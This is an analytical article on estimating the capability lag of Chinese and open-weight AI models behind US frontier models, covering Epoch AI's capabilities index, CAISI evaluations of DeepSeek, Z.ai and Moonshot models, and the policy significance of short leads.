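# How far behind the leading AI developers are their followers in other countries, and what short leads mean for rivalry between states

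## What a catch-up lag is and how it is calculated

A catch-up lag is the time between one AI developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Researchers calculate it between companies, between models that anyone can download and models that only their makers can run, and most often between countries. By the scores of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, so governments usually ask about China's lag.

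Most estimates made in 2026 fall between about three and nine months. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put GLM-5.2, a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind the US model it equalled. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on computer hacking in July and found it four to seven months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly eight months behind. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave a lag of six and a half months, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* started from an estimate of six to seven months and arrived at about nine. Some of the spread comes from using different tests and models.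 The rest comes from calculating "lag" in different ways, which give different answers even from the same scores.

### The developers, their models and the tests

The US companies OpenAI (the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) have built most of the leading models. Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI, compete with them. Chinese developers include large technology firms, such as Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI (2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

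Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. China's lag on a given day is the lag of the best Chinese model that day, so the lab being measured can change. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were within a quarter of a point of each other on Epoch AI's index.

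A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as science questions or faults to repair in real software. A model can do well on one and badly on the next, so several organisations combine many benchmarks into a single number. Two of these recur in the debate. Epoch AI estimates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) statistically from whatever benchmark results exist for each model, and the company Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index from a set of tests with weights that it chooses. The choice between them can change the answer severalfold. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with US models just after its announcement in July and found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. (Epoch AI had not yet scored the model, so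 the ECI figure rests on the pseudonymous author's own estimate.)

Sources also differ over who the follower is. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, others can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). Most Chinese developers publish their weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), while the leading US companies mostly do not. Writers therefore often use the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones to stand in for the lag of Chinese models behind US ones, or the reverse. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* takes Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models as its starting point for Chinese ones.

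Open models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen 4 in 2026 only through an API. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google has the open Gemma series, and the French company Mistral has released both open and closed models. For some weeks in the summer of 2024, the best open model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time. This probably helps explain why Epoch AI's average lag up to late 2025 was about three and a half months for open models and seven for Chinese models, though it also calculated the two averages differently.

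### Score gap and lag

The frontier is the best capability score that any released model has reached by a given date. A follower's distance from it can be measured in score or in time. The score gap is the difference in score between the best leading model and the best following model on the same date. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. On a graph with time along the bottom, each side's best score so far forms a line that rises in steps. The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

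In this invented example, a leader and a follower release models over two years, and it is now month 24.

| Score | Month in which the leader reached it | Month in which the follower reached it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 months |
| 104 | 4 | 10 | 6 months |
| 108 | 8 | 15 | 7 months |
| 112 | 12 | 20 | 8 months |
| 116 | 16 | not yet | at least 8 months |
| 120 | 20 | not yet | at least 4 months |

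The score gap today is 120 − 112 = 8 points. The lag depends on how one asks for it.

The **average wait** is the mean time the follower took to match the leader's models, counting only those it has matched. The follower took five, six, seven and eight months to match the leader's first four models, an average of 6.5 months. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for open models in October 2025, averaging the horizontal distance over the score levels that both sides had reached.

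The **age of the equal** is the age of the frontier model that the follower's best model equals today. The follower's best model scores 112, which the leader reached in month 12, so the lag by this measure is twelve months. When the follower released that model in month 20, the lag was eight months. It has grown since because the follower has released nothing new.

Many published figures measure the lag up to the follower's release day. yaroslavvb defines the lag as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached at least the same score. AISI calculates its range in a similar way. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short hacking tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer exercises, so the lags are four and seven months respectively.

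In its comparison of the US and China, Epoch AI measures the lag from the last time the frontier was no better than the follower's best model. In the example, the frontier stayed at 112 until month 16, so today's lag is eight months by this method, compared with twelve when counted from the month the frontier first reached 112. Epoch AI calculates this lag for every day in its record and averages the results.

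**Trend conversion** expresses a score gap as the time the frontier takes to gain that many points. The leader gains 12 points a year, so an 8-point gap equals a lag of 8 ÷ 12 of a year, or eight months.

The same set of scores has now given lags of 6.5, 8 and 12 months, all correctly calculated. Real scores are messier, because a follower's model rarely matches an old frontier score exactly. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 fell between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from the weaker model gives a lag of 5.3 months, and counting from the stronger gives 4.4. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and measure the gap between them, which gave 6.1 months. This method treats both sides alike, but it hides sudden breaks in the trend, and some observers thought Kimi K3 was such a break.

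The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up affects the measured lag about as much. For open models in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months if the follower's score had to be statistically hard to tell from the leader's, and six months if it had to be higher than the leader's.

### Unfinished waits and faster progress

The average wait is biased downward because it leaves out models that the follower has not yet matched, which in the example are those that scored 116 and 120. Statisticians call this censoring. The record stops before some waits have ended, and long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. If the follower keeps gaining four points every five months, it will reach 116 in month 25 and 120 in month 30, after waits of nine and ten months. The average over all six models will then be 7.5 months, one month longer than the average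 of the four finished waits.

For example, OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by the end of that year no Chinese model had surpassed its ECI score. An average of only completed catch-up times would have left out o3, even though about eight months had already passed, longer than the average Chinese lag of seven months. Epoch AI's day-by-day count includes such cases because the measured lag grows with each day that no Chinese model matches the score.

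Score gaps can also mislead because their size depends on the speed of progress. If the leader in the example gained 24 points a year and the follower stayed eight months behind, the gap would double from 8 points to 16. Anyone looking only at the scores would conclude that the follower was falling further behind.

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to produce a long chain of working before they answer). The rate for models of the older kind is 6 points a year. A constant lag of six months is therefore a gap of 7 points at the faster rate and 3 points at the slower rate.

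Any error in the estimated yearly rate of progress also affects a lag converted from a score gap. Epoch AI's average score gap for open models in early 2026 was 8 points, or almost seven months at 14 points a year. Its direct count from dates over the same period gave four months, or six under the stricter rule. A lag calculated from a score gap should probably be used as a rough check on one counted from dates.

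### Looking back and forecasting

All of these calculations measure a backward lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forecast estimates when the follower will match today's leader. In the example, this happens in month 30, six months from now and ten months after the leader released its best model. That ten-month lag is longer than the eight-month backward lag because the follower is improving more slowly than the leader.

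Looking back and forecasting can give very different lags. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by looking back, but projected that Chinese models would take until March 2027 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced eleven months earlier, in April 2026. Projections from the separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave a lag of a little under nine months. Any such forecast depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research, so it is more uncertain than a backward count.

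The two nine-month figures in circulation at the end of 2026 refer to different things. The one in Tom's Hardware is a projection of what the lag might be if US companies succeed in curbing distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The one in ChinaTalk corrects Epoch AI's average backward lag of about seven months by adding two, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

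Some evidence supports the correction. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 notes that it may not have been the version Anthropic later described. The two-month figure is still one author's judgement, and outsiders can do little to check it. Lags counted from release dates are based on when capabilities became available, which can be some time after a company first had them.

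### Why states might care about a few months

A state's relative gains are what it gains from an arrangement compared with what its rival gains. A government that worries about them may turn down an agreement that would benefit both sides if it expects its rival to benefit more.

The length of a lead matters most directly to this worry when governments consider slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that US companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. Qian starts from this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. On Amodei's reasoning, if the estimated lag is wrong by three months, so is the estimate of how long the United States could safely wait. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, concluded from a lead of "six to nine months"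 that every month counts. The Next Web (2026) reported that by early July he was describing GLM-5.2 as equal to the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A short lead may also be a bigger advantage than it sounds. According to the estimate scaling01 uses, the length of software task that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. A follower eight months behind could then complete tasks only a quarter as long. But 80,000 Hours points out that whatever is dangerous in the best American model will probably appear in a Chinese one about six months later, so the lag is also a period of warning.

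Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that democracies must keep the lead. It is much less clear how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, and none had a clear answer.

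## Lags measured on combined benchmark scores

Developers rarely test their models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every new model scores close to 100%. A combined score therefore has to put models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale even though few tests suit both. Epoch AI does this with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach for AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled version that Epoch AI updates.

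### How Epoch AI calculates the index

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, as it stood in December 2026, each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they give the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%, with a steepness set by the benchmark's slope. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on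 ARC-AGI.

The curves can also be used to estimate a model's capability from its score, which puts different models on one scale. Scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI both indicate a capability of about 150, so two models can be compared even if they took no test in common. Epoch AI doesn't know the curves in advance, so it estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Scores from models that took the same two tests show how hard one test is relative to the other. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power.

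Real scores scatter around the curves, so each model has a range of plausible capabilities. The published ECI score is the average of that range, and the 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90% are included.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, because the data alone do not determine the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The two anchors have no interval, and any other model's interval is for its position relative to them. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI planned to keep the anchors as it added benchmarks, but it now says it may revisit them.

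Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR. On that basis, a model 8 points behind another can handle tasks about a third as long.

Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. Gaps in points should therefore not be compared across editions. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 edition, but three points below in the edition of 1 September 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, rose from 134.8 to 140.6 between the same two editions.

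### Why eight points and four months do not match

Epoch AI has published three average lags based on the index.

| Follower and leader | Period | Average lag | Average score gap | When the follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models | January 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | not given | Its score is within 1 point |
| Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) | The difference is not statistically significant |
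| Open and closed models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) | It comes out ahead in at least 5% of refits |

The 14-month maximum lag for China runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI rounded the 3.5-month figure for open models to three months in its headline.

The gap for open models in 2026 is 8 points. That equals almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, or 6.4 months at 15 points a year. Both figures are longer than the average lag of four months.

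Most of the difference comes from the looser of Epoch AI's two rules for catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. Under the looser rule, an open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits, even if its published score was lower. This gives a lag of four months, compared with six under the stricter rule. At the current pace, scores rise by a little over two points in those two months.

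Six months is still slightly too low. Applying the strict rule day by day to the scores that Epoch AI published with this finding gives an average of about seven months, or 6.7 if GLM-5.1, which scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, counts as level with it. Kimi K2.5 was the best open model on 70 of the 148 days, and on those days the frontier had passed its score 5.7 to 8 months earlier. It is not clear why Epoch AI's own strict figure is lower, but a gap of 8 points implies a lag of seven months.

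Censoring does not explain the mismatch, because Epoch AI counted this lag day by day, as it did for China. The selection of models does not explain it either, because the lag and the score gap are based on the same models.

Censoring probably shortened the October 2025 lag estimate, which covers only scores that open models had already reached. The best open model Epoch AI had scored by then, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, was ten points below GPT-5. The average lag left out most of the scores between the two models, although the average score gap included the months when the difference was that large. Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one, but because the method changed, this is poor evidence that open models fell further behind.

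The four-month figure is best read as how far back one must go to find a frontier model that the best open model might plausibly equal. Six to seven months is the better estimate of the lag itself. It is also close to the seven-month average for China, which is expected because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### The lag of each Chinese record

The table below uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. It lists every Chinese model since May 2024 that scored higher than all earlier Chinese models, along with the first US model to score at least as high. The lag is the time between the US model's release and the Chinese model's release.

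| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model at that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
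| DeepSeek-R1 (new version) | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
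| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

The lag fell from more than a year in mid-2024 to about one month when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to between seven and eight months over the following winter, and by July 2026 had fallen to 4.4 months.

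R1's lag is one month if counted from o1, the first US model to score higher than R1, but four months if counted from o1-mini, the last record-setting US model that R1 beat. Epoch AI probably counted from o1-mini to get its minimum lag of four months for China.

How long US records lasted before a Chinese model beat them also suggests that the lag narrowed in 2026. Chinese developers took 9.4 months to pass o3, eight to pass GPT-5 and six to pass Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K3 then passed GPT-5.2 Pro after 7.1 months and GPT-5.3-Codex after 5.3.

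These lags are less precise than they look. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The US frontier reached the bottom of that range 7.1 months before K3's release and the top 2.8 months before. Even if the US scores are exactly right, K3's lag could therefore be anywhere from about three to seven months.

On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the smallest gap of the year. The gap narrowed partly because the top score had stopped rising. New US models had set a record about every seven and a half weeks since September 2024, but none in Epoch AI's table had beaten Claude Fable 5 since its release on 9 June. If the top score had stayed on its trend, it would have been about 165 by September, nearly 8 points ahead of K3.

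There is much less evidence for the autumn. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article gives neither the scores nor the method. The figure is most likely a score gap converted into time, in which case the gap is 7 or 8 points. It cannot be the time a follower took to match Claude Opus 5.5, because that model came out only in September.

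Kimi K3's gap on 1 September was 4.4 months by the same conversion, so the lag probably grew again in the autumn, by about two months. But GLM-5.3 may not have been the best Chinese model on the index, and Tom's Hardware itself names Kimi K3.1 Pro as China's leader in November. It also expects Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 to have widened the gap.

### Missing results, late tests and targeted benchmarks

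Chinese models often enter the index late, which can make the lag look longer than it is. When Epoch AI published its October 2025 comparison, it had not yet scored the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B that Alibaba had released in July. That model later scored almost three points higher than the May version of R1, which Epoch AI had treated as the best open model. Epoch AI warned in October that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

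A missing score does not always affect the measured lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no score in the comparison that ended in May 2026, but Epoch AI later scored it below Kimi K2.6, so including it would not have changed the lag. GLM-5.3 is also missing from the September table. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risks, and that the model tied with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Adding GLM-5.3 to the ECI might have changed the Chinese record only slightly.

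Even a model with enough results to qualify can have a very uncertain score. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the frontier.

Benchmark targeting may have the opposite effect, making the index understate the lag. Developers can train their models to do well on particular public tests, which raises their scores more than their general ability. Epoch AI reports evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models target the public ones more aggressively.

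Z.ai has a financial reason to target benchmarks, because high scores on well-known indexes directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. But Interconnects says subtle targeting is standard practice at a remarkable number of labs, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Targeting distorts the measured lag only if followers do more of it than leaders.

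Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI limits this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

CAISI, which has its own IRT scale, provides an outside check on GLM-5.2's score. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, so the Chinese model did no better against GPT-5.2 on the index than in the government's tests. This is some evidence against a large distortion, though only for one model.

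A more basic objection is that one number cannot describe models with different strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four separate abilities for each model instead of a single capability, and notes that Epoch AI's own analysis also found more than one dimension in the scores. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A more important problem for measuring lags is that a follower can match an old frontier model on the index and still be much further behind on one kind of task, such as the very hard mathematics problems in the FrontierMath benchmark.

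## Government tests of Chinese models

Epoch AI builds its index from whatever benchmark results exist for a model, whereas a government agency can run every model itself under the same conditions and include questions that no developer has seen. In the United States, CAISI does this work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI published four overall assessments between September 2025 and July 2026. The two from 2026 each matched a Chinese model to an older US one, which gives a lag in months.

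### The first two assessments

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four US models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. V3.1 was the strongest of the three, but the best US model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

Tests of knowledge showed almost no gap. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, V3.1 got 89% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 90%. The gap was wider on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

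In December, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, was the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored an average of 4.3 percentage points higher than V3.1 across the eight benchmarks in CAISI's table. It gained nearly 14 points on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software vulnerabilities, but none on Cybench.

Kimi K2 Thinking still scored below Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, on both hacking benchmarks and on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests how well models repair faults in real software. It was therefore more than five months behind on those tasks. But it scored 93% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly above GPT-5.

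### How CAISI dates a model

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment on 1 May. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out benchmarks, tests whose questions are not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, gives a model a command-line program and asks for the same program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles that a few outside companies may have seen. These are the results, as percentages:

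| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
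| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Capability score (points) | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The capability scores in the last row come from item response theory, in a simpler form than Epoch AI's. CAISI fits individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, and each question has a difficulty but no slope. A model of capability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability

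p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same question, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂).

CAISI publishes θ on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance on a harder task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 58% chance. CAISI later restated the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which raises the ratio to about 14.

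Each domain has equal weight in the calculation, as does each benchmark within a domain. CAISI also ran every model in the same simple agent program and limited the number of tokens (fragments of text) each could read and write. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A token counts in full when the model writes it, 25% when the model first reads it, and 2% each time the model rereads it. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read 1 million new ones, and reread tokens 9 million times would use 300,000 + 250,000 + 180,000 = 730,000 weighted tokens.

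On this scale V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it was eight months behind. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the US line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

V4's score has a statistical margin of error of 28 points either way. Since V4 is about level with GPT-5, the US frontier must have gained roughly 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or nearly 60 a month. The margin therefore equals only about half a month of progress, and it matters far less than the choice of tests.

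### Two months behind or eight

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. On CAISI's suite of tests, V4 lags by eight months. When CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got the result DeepSeek had reported, so the dispute is not about false scores.

The estimate of how far V4 lags depends on which of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table are counted. On six of them, V4 averages 88% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 87%, which alone would suggest that V4 is about two months behind. On the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 averages 41%, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 56% and GPT-5.5 averages 76%. DeepSeek did not report results for any of these three.

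V4's nearly equal scores in mathematics are weak evidence that its lag is small. The problems are of advanced high-school level, and all four models solve at least 90% of them. If V4 has a 97% chance of solving a problem, its odds are about 32 to 1. The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 would multiply those odds by twelve, which would raise the chance to 99.7%, a difference of less than three percentage points.

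The two software benchmarks differ much more. V4 is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified seems to separate today's models poorly, whoever made them, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, is 8 points behind on the public benchmark and 37 on the private one. DeepSeek may also have trained V4 towards the public test, or the model may have seen some of the answers, but V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges.

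The table therefore shows that DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks hid most of V4's weaknesses. It does not show that DeepSeek trained on the tests.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its findings a month later. Its match for the model, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, again as percentages:

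| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
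| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it scored 19 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on PortBench, and well below even the older Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 12 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, so in this case the public benchmark is evidence against Z.ai's claim too.

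The scores are weak evidence that China's lag fell from eight months to six between April and June. On the eight benchmarks used to test both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 averages 76.8% and V4 averages 75.3%, and most of the difference comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

CAISI had changed the tests between the two calculations. The July calculation used 15 benchmarks but none for abstract reasoning, because it left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI also added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and V4 has no score on it. Much of the two-month improvement could come from these changes. Measuring it properly would require comparing both Chinese models on the same set of benchmarks.

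CAISI's later tests cover only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI's most recent estimate of the overall lag is therefore six months, for GLM-5.2, and that estimate predates both models.

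### Objections to the tests

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace V4's low overall score to the same three benchmarks. They note that CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and estimated the rest statistically, and that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The ARC-AGI-2 scoring matters little for the lag, because CAISI scored the US models the same way, but the estimated hacking score is a more serious weakness.

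CAISI's weighting gives these three results half of the total weight, although they are only a third of V4's nine benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only benchmark in its domain and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only hacking benchmark V4 was tested on, so each carries a fifth of the weight. PortBench carries a tenth. On the four benchmarks that also appear in the table for Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 scores higher than GPT-5 did in 2025. Different test settings may explain some of that difference, but V4's overall match with GPT-5 probably depends heavily on the harder benchmarks.

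CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. That rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well, but CAISI could still have chosen the kinds of test on which Chinese models tend to be weak. Epoch AI's ECI is more reassuring, because it uses different benchmarks and puts V4 in much the same place as CAISI's index does. On the ECI, V4 scores below Kimi K2.6, which is only one point above GPT-5.

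That check also shows that V4 may not have been the best Chinese model of the spring. CAISI said only that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so the estimate of eight months is sound for V4 but may overstate how far behind China was.

It is less certain whether the lag was growing. The chart in CAISI's V4 report shows the US and Chinese trend lines moving apart. The Decoder objected that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly constant, and Brand and Lambert objected that open models had stayed roughly three to seven months behind on the ECI since R1. According to Digital Today, V4 scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, released three months earlier. That is a gain of about 65 points a month, slightly faster than the US frontier over the previous eight months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison gives no evidence that the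 gap widened in 2026.

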